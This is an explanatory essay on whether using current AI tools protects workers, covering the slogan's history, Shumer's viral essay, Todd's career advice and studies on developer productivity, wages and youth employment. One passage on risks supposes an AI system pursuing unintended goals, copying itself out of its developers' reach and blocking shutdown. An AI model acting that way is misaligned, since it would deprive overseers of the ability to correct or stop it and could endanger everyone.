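# Does using today's AI tools protect people against the risks of more capable AI?

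## What the advice to use AI now is meant to protect against

Adoption advice is the recommendation that individuals learn and use current artificial intelligence (AI) tools to prepare for more capable AI. Economists, business professors, technology executives and career coaches all give it, and most people have heard it as the slogan "AI won't take your job, but someone using AI will." Critics reply that skill with today's tools will lose its value once a system can do the whole job unaided. They add that such skill has no bearing on dangers that threaten everyone at once, such as humans losing control of AI.

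### Where the slogan comes from

The sentence is older than chatbots and was first said about teachers. Transparent Language, a language-learning company, credits a version to Ray Clifford, long-time chancellor of the Defense Language Institute, the US military's language school: technology will not replace teachers, but teachers who use it well will replace those who do not. Michael Trucano, an education specialist, wrote almost the same thing in the World Bank's *Will technology replace teachers?*, which the World Economic Forum (2015) also published. Trucano argued from fifteen years of work on school technology in dozens of countries, and had not seen computers make teachers less central anywhere. Machines took over some routine work, such as attendance registers and multiple-choice tests, and schools then asked more of their teachers. Some officials had hoped computers would make teachers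 less central, and one pointed out to Trucano that computers don't have unions.

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, adopted the saying next. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. At a medical-imaging conference the following year, Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital described the contest as "man with AI versus man without AI", according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM* (2017). That November, Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz quoted Hinton's prediction at the profession's annual meeting in Chicago and replied that radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't. His reply became the headline of Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017* (2017).

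In *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, Langlotz (2019) based the advice to radiologists partly on the limits of the AI of the time, which could spot one disease or a handful. A full catalogue of radiology diagnoses has nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and imaging observations, and radiologists train to catch the rare ones as well as the common ones. Langlotz also dismissed as "fanciful" the idea of an artificial general intelligence that would replace the profession. In giving this advice, Langlotz openly assumed that no machine that could do the whole job was on its way.

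The assumption has held up so far in radiology. Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* reported in December 2025 that AI had changed the field significantly but had not replaced the people in it. That is good evidence for the first half of the slogan in one profession, but it doesn't support the second half, because radiologists could all have kept their jobs whether or not they used the software.

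Richard Baldwin, an economist at the Geneva Graduate Institute, brought the slogan to a general audience at the World Economic Forum's Growth Summit in 2023. "It's somebody using AI that will take your job," he said, as reported by Mok in *It's not AI that is going to take your job*. His example was a nurse whom a medical AI tool makes far more capable. He hoped such tools would lift the middle class by giving average workers nearly the know-how of an expensive colleague with 20 years' experience. A year later, in Business Insider's *This phrase about AI not taking your job sounds smart* (2024), he was not sure he had coined the phrase, and the earlier versions about teachers and radiologists justify that doubt.

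Also in 2023, Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School gave an interview titled "AI Won't Replace Humans – But Humans With AI Will Replace Humans Without AI". Although the title sounds like a warning to employees, Lakhani (2023) spoke largely to company leaders, urging them to run experiments and internal bootcamps because customers would come to expect AI. The announcement of his February 2026 talk, Harvard FAS's *When AI Is Smart, When It Is Wrong* (2026), describes the usual question of whether AI will replace experts or merely assist them as "incomplete". In the talk, Lakhani drew on two field experiments with skilled professionals, in which AI sped up and improved many tasks but also systematically led people into errors.

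The most prominent person giving this advice today is probably Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. In the Milken Institute's *A New Innovation Economy* (2025), the transcript of a conference interview, Huang called it "unquestionable" that "you're going to lose your job to somebody who uses AI", not to an AI. He had softened the claim by April 2026, when he said at Stanford, "It is unlikely most people will lose a job to AI," and concluded that everybody must use it, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune contrasted this with warnings from other business leaders, including Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic. Nvidia sells the hardware that AI runs on, so it earns more when more people use AI. That is a reason to check Huang's claim, but not to reject it. People with less to sell give similar advice, as do some others with a lot to sell, such as the entrepreneur Matt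 Shumer in a widely shared 2026 essay.

Trucano and Langlotz each explained which parts of a particular job the machine could not do. The slogan that spread to all workers keeps their conclusion but leaves out the explanation.

### What AI can do in December 2026

Most of these speakers had in mind a tool that answers a question or reads an image. Current systems also work as agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little or no human direction. At the same conference a year later, Huang described how a person could state an intention, such as planning a wedding, and the computer would work out a plan, open the web pages and spreadsheets it needs, and come back with results (Milken Institute, 2026). Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research.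 It has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI, many of them only for questions and drafts. Developers' methods for keeping the systems to their intended goals, and for noticing when they stray, are still imperfect.

### Four kinds of risk

The slogan is about jobs, but people offer it to friends and relatives who are anxious about AI in general. That anxiety includes at least four different worries.

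One risk is losing work or pay. Business Insider reported IBM's marketing chief as saying that the company's human resources staff fell from 800 to 60 after it automated repetitive tasks. People can also keep their jobs but lose income. *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job'*, an essay based on *Reshuffle*, a book about AI and the organisation of work, gives the example of session musicians. Streaming brought them more recording work than ever, but at rates that no longer justify the effort.

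People can also use AI to harm others through fraud, hacking and manipulation. A scammer might clone a young woman's voice from a few online videos, call her father, and beg for money to get out of jail. This threatens the father's savings and his ability to trust what he hears on the phone, rather than his job.

A third fear is that ordinary people will lose political power. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and the army, which gives citizens some leverage over those who govern them. If AI systems did the work of the tax office, the ministries and most of the police, a government could survive a general strike that would have brought down its predecessors.

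The last risk is that people lose control of AI. An AI system that runs a large part of a country's computer networks might pursue a goal its developers never intended, copy itself to machines they cannot reach, and block their attempts to switch it off. In the worst case, a system or group of systems with enough power would kill everyone, on purpose or as a side effect.

These dangers differ in how much one person's actions could matter. The father can hang up and call his daughter back, and a worker can retrain. But loss of political power and loss of human control would affect everyone, whatever their skills or preparations. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since hackers who break into a hospital harm patients however careful they are. Still, because of this difference, evidence about one kind of risk rarely applies to another. For example, evidence that AI makes an accountant faster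 does not show whether using it protects her from cloned voices, and it is even less relevant to whether humans will stay in charge.

### What would count as protection

A measure protects people if it makes a harm less likely or reduces the loss if the harm occurs. Good brakes make a crash less likely, and a seat belt makes injuries in a crash less severe.

The words "caused by the measure taken" matter a good deal when the measure is using AI. Business Insider cited a Morgan Stanley report on people with several sources of income, which found that those who used AI to raise their productivity earned 21 percent more on average than those who did not. AI may have raised their earnings, or busy, well-connected people with money for subscriptions may both earn more and try new software sooner. Nobody can tell which from the comparison alone, and only the first explanation would make AI a protection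 against low pay.

Much of the confusion over adoption advice comes from running together three claims:

- Using AI is useful now. It saves time or improves the work.
- Using AI now prepares a person for later systems. What people learn on today's tools still helps when better ones replace them.
- Using AI makes a person safe. It lowers the chance of a specific harm, or the damage from it.

Evidence for the first claim is the easiest to find. Business Insider also mentioned a 2023 study by MIT and Stanford in which access to AI raised workers' productivity by 14 percent on average, and by 34 percent among new or less skilled workers. The study doesn't settle the second claim, because later systems may need different skills, or none. In the 2025 interview, Huang himself called AI one of the easiest technologies to use in history, and told anyone who didn't know how to instruct it to ask the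 AI. If he is right, people who start later will have little to catch up on, which gives some reason to doubt the second claim.

Being useful with AI does not by itself make a worker's job safe, and the slogan's wording hides this. "Someone using AI will take your job" is a warning to people who do not use AI and contains no promise to those who do. If an insurer's five claims handlers all learn to use AI so well that one can do the work of five, and the number of claims stays the same, the insurer may keep one handler and dismiss four. The slogan would then be true, even though the four who lost their work to someone using AI were also using it.

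*The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job'* uses typists as an example. They used to compete on speed, accuracy and formatting, at a time when one mistake could mean retyping a document. Word processors made mistakes easy to correct. Typists expected that learning to use the new machine would keep them employed, but many of their employers found that everyone could now type their own letters. Typists were no longer needed as a separate job, however fast they were. The essay calls the slogan that AI won't take your job but someone using AI will "true, but utterly useless". That goes too far, because the slogan does give workers a reason to try the tools, which could be worth having if their job survives, though it doesn't help them find out whether it will.

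### Complements and substitutes

Whether it survives depends partly on whether AI is what economists call a complement, which makes a person's work more valuable, or a substitute, which does the work in the person's place.

Langlotz compared the radiology room of the future to a cockpit. Software would look for the tiny calcium deposits that can signal breast cancer and measure how liver tumours change between scans. The radiologist would weigh the findings and make the difficult diagnosis, much as a pilot with an autopilot can still look out of the window and overrule a faulty sensor. The software would be a complement to the radiologist, because an hour of the radiologist's judgement would serve more patients. If hospitals instead trusted the software to read every scan, write the report and send it to the surgeon, it would be a substitute, and knowing how to operate it would help the radiologist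 very little.

A single product can be both a substitute and a complement, as the tumour-measuring software replaces the radiologist's ruler but complements the radiologist. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic transmissions, which work without oversight, from collaboration tools, which work with an expert. It treats the difference as partly a matter of design. A company could build either sort of radiology AI, although according to the article the full range of a radiologist's work cannot be automated at present. A radiologist can decide to learn a program, but the firm that builds it and the hospital that buys it usually decide what it is for.

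### Two meanings of "general-purpose"

People on both sides of the argument describe AI as "general-purpose", and they often mean different things by it.

Economists use the phrase "general-purpose technology" for an invention that spreads through the whole economy, as electricity did. Such a technology does not necessarily replace the people who use it. Huang expressed a similar idea in the 2025 interview when he placed AI third in a series, after the infrastructure for energy and the infrastructure for information. In Business Insider, Baldwin compared AI to a lawn mower or a power drill, which makes the job easier but still needs someone to operate it.

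A general-purpose system is an AI that can do nearly all the tasks in most jobs, including deciding what to do next. It is close to what many people call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Critics of the advice to use AI now are usually thinking of this kind of system. No such system exists yet, and forecasters disagree by a decade or more about when one will.

The two meanings lead to opposite expectations about whether the user will still be needed. Factories with electric motors still needed people to decide what to make and to notice when an order was wrong, and people who understood the new machinery could do this better. A general-purpose system would, by definition, do that work too. A supporter of adoption advice might point to the workers who prospered with electricity, and a critic might ask what use an operator is to a machine that operates itself. Both could be correct without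 disagreeing, because they would be talking about different meanings of more capable AI.

A speaker can easily switch between treating AI as a tool and treating it as an automated worker, as Huang did in an interview. Huang said that older information technology was a tool somebody had to sit in front of and use, whereas AI "has the ability to automate", like a "digital robot" at work in a data center. A few minutes later, Huang advised everyone to use AI so as not to lose out to somebody who does. That advice makes sense for a tool that needs a user. But the robot does not need anyone sitting in front of it, so Huang would have to explain what the skilled user is still there to do.

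## The case for learning to use AI tools now

Some supporters of the advice to adopt AI tools think skilled users will be needed for some years yet, though they don't claim this will last forever. They think a person who starts now can learn and earn enough in those years to be better off afterwards.

### The argument in four premises

At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. Current AI tools raise what a person can do.
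2. People who start early gain more than people who start late.
3. What people learn on today's tools carries over to later systems.
4. People can turn the gains into lasting security, such as savings, a better position or useful contacts.

If all this is true, someone who learns to use AI now is less likely to lose work or pay when more capable AI arrives, or will suffer less from the loss.

Take a bookkeeper who spends much of each month matching her clients' receipts to their bank statements. She learns to hand the matching to an AI agent, and three days' work now takes one. Few of her rivals have done the same, so she can take on more clients at the old fee. When a better agent comes out, she already knows which clients keep chaotic records and which mistakes to look for, so she has it working within a week. Meanwhile, she pays off her mortgage, and one of her clients offers her a job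 running its finance department.

Premises 3 and 4 offer separate routes to safety, so the argument does not need every premise to hold. If the bookkeeper's skill keeps its value, she can go on earning even if she has saved nothing, and if it becomes worthless in 2029, she still owns her house. Showing that skill with today's tools goes out of date therefore rules out only the first route. Premise 2 matters most for the second, because the bookkeeper can charge the old fee for a third of the work only while most of her rivals still do it by hand.

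Productivity studies and individual cases support premise 1. *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing* (Chilson and Frazier, 2026) mentions Georgia Fort, an independent journalist who uses ChatGPT to format her newsletters and edit her videos, and who spends the ten hours she saves on further investigations. A story like Fort's can't establish the other three premises, because they are about the future or about other people.

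The conclusion covers only work and pay. None of the four premises is relevant to fraud, political power or whether humans keep control of AI.

### Matt Shumer's essay

The best-known version of the argument came from Matt Shumer, chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes AI writing tools. He posted "Something Big Is Happening" on X on 10 February 2026. *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026) reported more than 55 million views in about a day, and a week later *The AI panic ignores something important* (Olson, 2026) reported over 80 million. Very few essays about AI have reached so many people, even allowing that both figures come from X, whose counts are not always reliable, and that many of those counted will have scrolled past the 5,000-word text.

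In the interview *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), Shumer said he wrote the post for his mother and father, after a Super Bowl weekend at home trying to explain to them what was going on. He used AI to write it. He gave a model some articles he admired, told it where he agreed and disagreed, and had it interview him. The first round of questions alone took more than an hour.

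A new coding model from OpenAI had alarmed Shumer. In *Something big is happening in AI*, the shortened version that Fortune published, Shumer (2026) wrote that he no longer did the technical work of his job. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to find it finished. The AI had written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through the buttons and corrected what didn't work. Shumer expected lawyers, accountants, doctors and consultants to have the same experience within one to five years, and perhaps sooner.

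Shumer's advice is modest compared with his forecast. He told readers to pay $20 a month for Claude or ChatGPT and select the most capable model, because the free versions were over a year behind and the default was often a weaker model. He also told them to bring the AI their real work instead of quick questions. A lawyer might give it a whole contract and ask for a counterproposal, and an accountant might give it a client's full tax return to see what it finds. He recommended spending an hour a day getting it to do something they hadn't tried before. After six months, he promised, they would understand what is coming better than 99 percent of the people around them. He gave no source for the figure, which seems to be a guess about how few people were practising.

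Shumer puts little weight on mastering any particular product. He expected the models of early 2026 to be obsolete within a year, and he expected people to have to redo the routines they had built around them. He thinks "the muscle of learning new ones quickly" will last. This is a narrow version of premise 3, in which the bookkeeper's knowledge of her current agent is nearly worthless in the long run and only her habit of trying new ones remains useful.

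Other parts of the essay seem to undermine this advice. He writes that AI is "a general substitute for cognitive work", unlike earlier machines, which replaced one skill at a time. Displaced factory workers could retrain for office jobs, but with AI, "whatever you retrain for, it's improving at that too." He also says that being early helps only for a while, because "once everyone figures it out, the advantage disappears." If both statements are true, it is not clear why anyone should spend an hour a day learning to direct AI that will soon work without direction.

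Shumer answers this in his paragraphs about money and time, where he tells readers to build savings, to be wary of debts that assume their present income, and to look for fixed expenses that lock them in. He also tells them to move towards work that AI will take longer to reach, such as jobs that require physical presence, long-standing trust or a licensed person to sign off. He says none of these gives permanent protection, but that they "buy time". He therefore relies on premise 4, because his plan is for a person to get ahead while few others are trying and to use the lead before it disappears.

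That position is consistent but more limited than its urgent tone suggests. The protection it describes could help someone through a few bad years, but would do much less for a person whose work nobody will ever pay for again. Much of that protection also has little to do with AI. Savings help a worker who has never used a chatbot as much as one who uses it daily, so using AI adds protection only through the extra money it brings in.

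### The charge that it is a sales pitch

Many readers thought Shumer was selling something. Writing in Forbes, Paulo Carvao accepted some of Shumer's advice but said the essay "reads at times like a sales pitch", according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*. He objected that Shumer "frames paid AI subscriptions as a form of insurance against obsolescence". Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reported that people argued about the essay on social media, where some dismissed it as an AI-generated advertisement. Others brought up Shumer's earlier announcement that he was releasing the world's "top open-source model", a claim that two Guardian journalists said was false.

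Shumer has an indirect interest in this advice. He recommends subscriptions to products from OpenAI and Anthropic, not his own company, but he builds on such models, invests in the field, and invites readers to follow him on X to learn which model is currently best. Pedro Pavón, who teaches AI law, points out that the value of Shumer's company rises when people feel that AI is urgent. Pavón still ends *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* by telling readers to use the tools and pay the $20, though he thinks an hour a day would be laughably little if the forecast were right.

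People who advise learning to use AI tools now might profit from that advice, but this is a weak reason to reject it, because anyone can test it for the price of a month's subscription.

The conflict of interest matters more for the claim that readers have only a short time to act, because they can't check that claim themselves and it is the reason they hurry.

Shumer's summary was milder than his essay. He told CNBC that his "core message" was that people in the workforce should experiment with AI tools "so they can understand what's coming", and said afterwards that he hadn't meant to frighten anyone. Chilson and Frazier, who work at the pro-technology Abundance Institute, doubted this because the essay opened with a pandemic that killed millions. They want more people to use AI, and wish he had described it as an opportunity open to anyone with a smartphone.

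Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, disputed the forecast. Programmers can check code automatically, because bad code often fails to run or fails its tests, and AI companies can use those checks to train better coding models. "There are no compilers for law," he wrote, meaning that no program can check whether a legal brief is good. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, human experts judging AI's work agreed with one another only about 71 percent of the time. Kahn therefore expected AI to remain an assistant in many professions for longer than Shumer believed. Agents have become much better at long software tasks since he wrote, but his argument was about fields where answers are harder to check.

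The case for learning to use AI is stronger if Kahn is right, because people would still be doing the work, with AI assisting them. But if change comes as fast as Shumer expects, his readers will have less time to benefit from his advice.

### Benjamin Todd's argument that the next step is the same either way

In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* (2025), Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, responds to readers who expect AI to do everything eventually. He begins with cash machines. After they spread through American banks in the 1990s, the average branch went from 21 tellers to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened enough new ones that the total number of tellers rose for two decades. The remaining tellers spent their time talking to customers instead of counting money. Then online banking took over much more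 of the job, and the number of tellers fell.

Todd sees two opposing effects in this history. A tool that does part of a job makes each worker more productive, which can lead employers to hire more of them, but a tool that does nearly the whole job removes the reason to hire them. He admits that when a job is about half automated, it is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

From this he draws his advice:

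- If AI only ever does part of people's work, the skills it lacks will rise in value, and people should learn those.
- If AI eventually does all of it, a period of partial automation will come first, and the same skills will rise in value during that period.
- So people should learn those skills in both cases. Those who fear full automation also have a reason to save more.

Todd has in mind skills that are hard for AI, useful alongside it, hard for other people to learn, and used to make things that people would buy more of if they were cheaper. Taxis meet the last condition, because people took more rides once Uber made them cheap and convenient. Tax returns don't, because people don't file more of them when the price falls. Tailoring bespoke Neapolitan suits is hard for AI, but better AI doesn't make it more valuable. Directing AI fits these conditions well, because better AI gives the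 person in charge more to direct. Todd's top piece of practical advice is to learn to use AI to solve real problems, which many people can start doing in their current jobs.

This is a better argument than the slogan because it doesn't require the user to stay useful for ever, but it does require partial automation to last long enough for the user to benefit from learning the tools. If the bookkeeper needs a year to become good with agents, and clients go on needing bookkeepers for ten, she has nine years to benefit. If they need them for only eighteen months, she has six months. Todd's conclusion is therefore most convincing for steps that bring benefits quickly, such as trying a new tool at work, and least convincing for long, expensive training. The person's own occupation also has to go through a long enough period of partial automation. Tellers had two good decades, but call-centre workers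 might go from lightly assisted to unnecessary in a couple of years.

Todd discussed the same topics in a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours (Qureshi, 2026). He had become more worried about how fast AI might advance. Forecasters he respected had told him there was about a 10 percent chance that AI would begin to automate AI research that year, and he set out three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. His advice about jobs had hardly changed. He still expected productivity and pay in each occupation to rise, then decline once AI could do all of the work, and he suggested that people move to jobs where the decline would come later.

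His new example of the rising phase was radiologists. He said they spend only about a third of their time analysing images, and the rest on things like talking to patients and colleagues or deciding whether to trust a scan. If software halved the time they spend on images, an hour's work would take 50 minutes, and each radiologist could do 20 percent more. A hospital might respond by hiring more radiologists.

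In the 2026 interview, Todd also gave more attention to "relational jobs", such as caregiving, in which customers want a human being. He advised against telling a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber, because white-collar pay is still so much higher that plumbers' pay might take a long time to overtake it. He did not claim that any of this would work permanently, and recommended moving to whichever skills pay best at each stage.

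Todd considers loss of control over AI one of the most important risks, but he doesn't suggest that skill with AI tools protects against it. For people who want to help without changing careers, he recommends donating, spreading accurate ideas about AI, and building political support for a possible pause in AI development.

### A competitive edge, first-hand knowledge and practice in adapting

Someone who follows Shumer's advice for six months might gain an advantage over colleagues, a better idea of what AI can do, and some practice coping with change. Advocates often mention these benefits together, but each depends on different premises.

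Shumer is referring to the edge when he calls being early the biggest advantage a person can have. *Most people have no idea how good AI is*, a column in the London business paper City AM, repeats his example of an employee who walks into a meeting having used AI to do an analysis in an hour instead of three days. She impresses people because the others took three days. This is a relative advantage, which comes from being ahead of others and disappears when they catch up. It depends on premises 1 and 2, and it protects her after her colleagues catch up only if premise 4 is also true and she has already been promoted or saved some money.

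First-hand knowledge of AI tools is useful even to someone who isn't ahead of others in using them. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI at work, told a CNBC conference of human resources officers that "no one knows anything" about AI and jobs, including the leading AI companies. According to a copy of CNBC's report on AllMind, the companies told him they read his posts on X to find out what people use their products for. If they don't know what AI can do for a bookkeeper, she may have to find out by trying it in her own work.

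In *Advice for Living in A World Being Changed by AI*, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website Clearer Thinking, says he thinks many people underrate AI because they have tried only free versions or haven't tried it for a year. His own test was to build a working online game in under twelve hours without writing any code himself. He suggests that readers learn what current AI can do, then ask what their field will look like once everyone in it uses that AI, including which tasks would speed up and which would become unnecessary. He then suggests asking again, supposing that AI improves as much in the next 18 months as it did in the last 18.

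This kind of knowledge doesn't depend on premise 2 or, strictly, on premise 1. A translator might give an AI model a week's worth of her assignments and find that her clients couldn't tell its versions from hers. The tool wouldn't have made her better at her job, but she would have a reason to put off buying a flat and to start looking for other work, perhaps two years earlier than she otherwise would have. Greenberg names translation as a field he would avoid entering now. She does need a form of premise 3, because today's models have to be some guide to tomorrow's, and a form of premise 4, because the warning is of little use if she can't afford to act on it.

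She also needs far less than an hour a day. She could probably learn most of what she wants to know by spending a few afternoons with the best available model and repeating this every few months. Greenberg adds that refusing to use AI on ethical grounds is a valid choice, and that the rest of his advice may still apply to people who make it. They could ask a colleague to run the test.

Shumer thinks the longest-lasting benefit will be practice in adapting, and he tells readers to get comfortable "being a beginner repeatedly". The marketing speaker Matt Britton made a similar point on American television in July 2025, in a discussion of Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about jobs. Familiarity with AI reduces anxiety and increases adaptability, according to *Will AI Take Your Job?* (2025), a page on Britton's website. This benefit depends on the broadest form of premise 3, that a general habit carries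 over even though the tools do not. Neither man offers evidence for that. Someone who has learned three chatbots will probably learn a fourth quickly, but it is much less clear that she will find it easier to become a nurse. And if Shumer is right that AI will keep improving at whatever people retrain for, being good at changing jobs will help her only while there are jobs to change to.

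## Whether AI users gain at work, and what is left when everyone uses AI

The bookkeeper who takes on more clients at her old fee assumes that AI lets her do more work and that she gains by starting before her rivals. Researchers have tested the first assumption mainly on software developers, who took up AI earlier than most professions and whose work leaves records that are easy to count. The best evidence on the second comes from people's pay.

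### How much more developers get done

The most reliable way to learn whether a tool helps is to give it to some people at random and withhold it from others. Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company did this with an early AI assistant that suggested the next lines of code. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined the results for 4,867 developers and found that access to the assistant raised the number of tasks they completed by about 26 percent, with a wide margin of error from roughly 6 to 46 percent.

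METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result in early 2025. Experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The tasks with AI took 19 percent longer, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 percent, yet the developers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster (Dubach 2026). This is a reason for caution about all reports of hours saved, even sincere ones.

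METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) found that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the newcomers 4 percent less, but neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR does not trust these figures, because the people who liked AI most had begun to avoid the trial. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people another reason not to join. It thinks the true gain was probably larger than the trial showed, and in a progress report METR (2026) wrote that recent models speed developers up materially.

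He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output, counted in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before it joins the main program. By April 2026 the average developer's monthly pull requests had risen from 21 to 44.

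Much else changed at the company in those months, so the doubling alone doesn't show what effect AI had. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among other developers there whose use of AI stayed the same. They estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. Only about 12 percent came when a developer started using AI, and the rest came with further use. Users and non-users alike shared the remainder of the doubling, which may or may not have been due to AI.

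Gains varied widely around the average. The heaviest users produced about three times as much as before, average users 5 to 26 percent more, and light users no more than before. He and colleagues warn that the most productive developers may use AI more, so these differences don't prove that more practice raises output. The company was also close to an ideal case, with no limits on developers' spending on AI tools, and the researchers treat their estimate as an upper bound.

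In their figures, developers produced on average 1.32 times as much three months after they started using AI, 1.27 times at six months and 1.41 times at nine. On these averages, a colleague who started six months later would soon have almost caught up. How much people used AI seems to have mattered more than how long ago they began, which counts somewhat against the premise that early starters gain more than late ones.

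### More code, but not much more software

The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company increasingly let AI do the checking, and the share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from 89 to 68 percent. Those reviewers often approved changes without a comment. The researchers found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, but this is a crude measure of quality, and it would miss any skill the developers lost by relying on the tools.

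Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied the same problem among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180 percent more changes to their code. But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out only 30 percent more releases, which are the finished versions that people can install.

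The gain shrinks because people still do some of the steps. A bakery with a machine that mixes dough ten times as fast can still sell only as many loaves as its oven can bake. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can make up for a lack of another. If it is below 1, a shortage of one input limits output however much there is of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 for AI's output and the human work that follows, so extra code is of little use unless people also check and release more of it.

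The researchers then checked whether people used the extra software. New apps became more common in three of the four app marketplaces they examined, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet, and the researchers can't tell which. Either way, more developers were competing for roughly the same amount of attention.

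The studies disagree about who gains most. Demirer and colleagues found larger gains for less active developers, while He and colleagues found similar gains for junior and senior engineers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of 30 million contributions to GitHub, in which less experienced programmers used AI most but experienced ones got the benefit. Beginners therefore can't safely assume that AI will help them more than it helps people with more experience.

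So the first premise holds for software, although AI raises finished output much less than it raises the amount of code. The premise is less certain in other fields. Demirer and colleagues caution that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI, and that their numbers may not apply elsewhere.

### Whether users earn more

Employers appear to pay well for AI skills. In a study of more than 10 million British job adverts, presented in the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages* (2026), jobs that asked for AI skills offered 23 percent more than comparable jobs, while a master's degree was associated with only 13 percent more. *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026), a computer simulation of a labour market, cites an estimate by researchers at Oxford and Copenhagen that AI skills raise pay by about 21 percent. The simulation gives every worker who successfully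 learns new skills an immediate 21 percent rise.

A real worker can't count on that. An employer who asks for AI skills may want somebody who can build AI systems, and a little practice with a chatbot won't qualify anyone for that job. People who learn AI also differ from people who don't. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) found that better-paid occupations use AI agents more, except among the occupations with the most educated workers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers before they used the tools. Such people would probably earn more than others even if AI did nothing for them.

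Economists had the same debate about computers in the 1990s. Alan Krueger found in 1993 that people who used computers at work earned more. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied in 1997 with a paper subtitled "Have Pencils Changed the Wage Structure Too?" They argued that well-paid people tend to use certain tools, and that giving other people those tools won't make them well paid.

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect early, including accounting, journalism, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to Denmark's monthly records of everyone's earnings. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor had such an employer. Users whose employers didn't encourage it earned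 about 4 percent more than that same comparison group.

Chatbot users already earned more than other workers before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the gap did not grow afterward. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out an average effect on earnings of more than 2 percent in either direction over the next two years. They found no gain among daily users, people who started in the first year, or those who said they saved over an hour a day. Among users, 97.7 percent said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

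This is the strongest evidence against the second premise, since early starters' pay did not pull ahead of other workers' in two years. But the records end in December 2024, before agents had spread through offices, and pay can take years to catch up with what people produce. Some users may also have benefited from easier or more interesting work instead of higher pay.

One hopeful exception was that chatbot users had become more likely to change occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Perhaps AI helped them learn a new job, as it might help an office clerk become an IT support worker, but people who had just changed jobs may also have found chatbots especially useful. And since people often change jobs for better pay, the 12 points can't all be a gain from AI. Too few people moved to raise average earnings, but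 using AI to prepare for a different job still seems a reasonable option for a worker who wants protection.

### Whether using AI keeps people in work

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied employment instead of pay, using the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million American employees. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations is now 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no such gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses.

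Employers were hiring fewer young workers, though those who already had jobs mostly kept them. The declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, while employment held steady or rose where they use it more to complement their own work. That fits what Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, heard from small-business owners who use AI heavily. They were building quick tools to simplify parts of their operations, not replacing staff.

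Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say they cannot yet settle whether AI caused the decline. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and allowing for that roughly halves the difference between the most and least exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the number of young people in several exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Some employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, or because of the wider economy.

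Even if AI caused the whole decline, the study would not show whether using AI protects anyone, because it compares occupations. A 24-year-old programmer who uses AI all day counts the same as one who never uses it. The Danish study does separate users from non-users, but its sample, drawn in June 2024, included only people who had jobs at the time, so it missed anyone who had used AI diligently and still lost their job before then.

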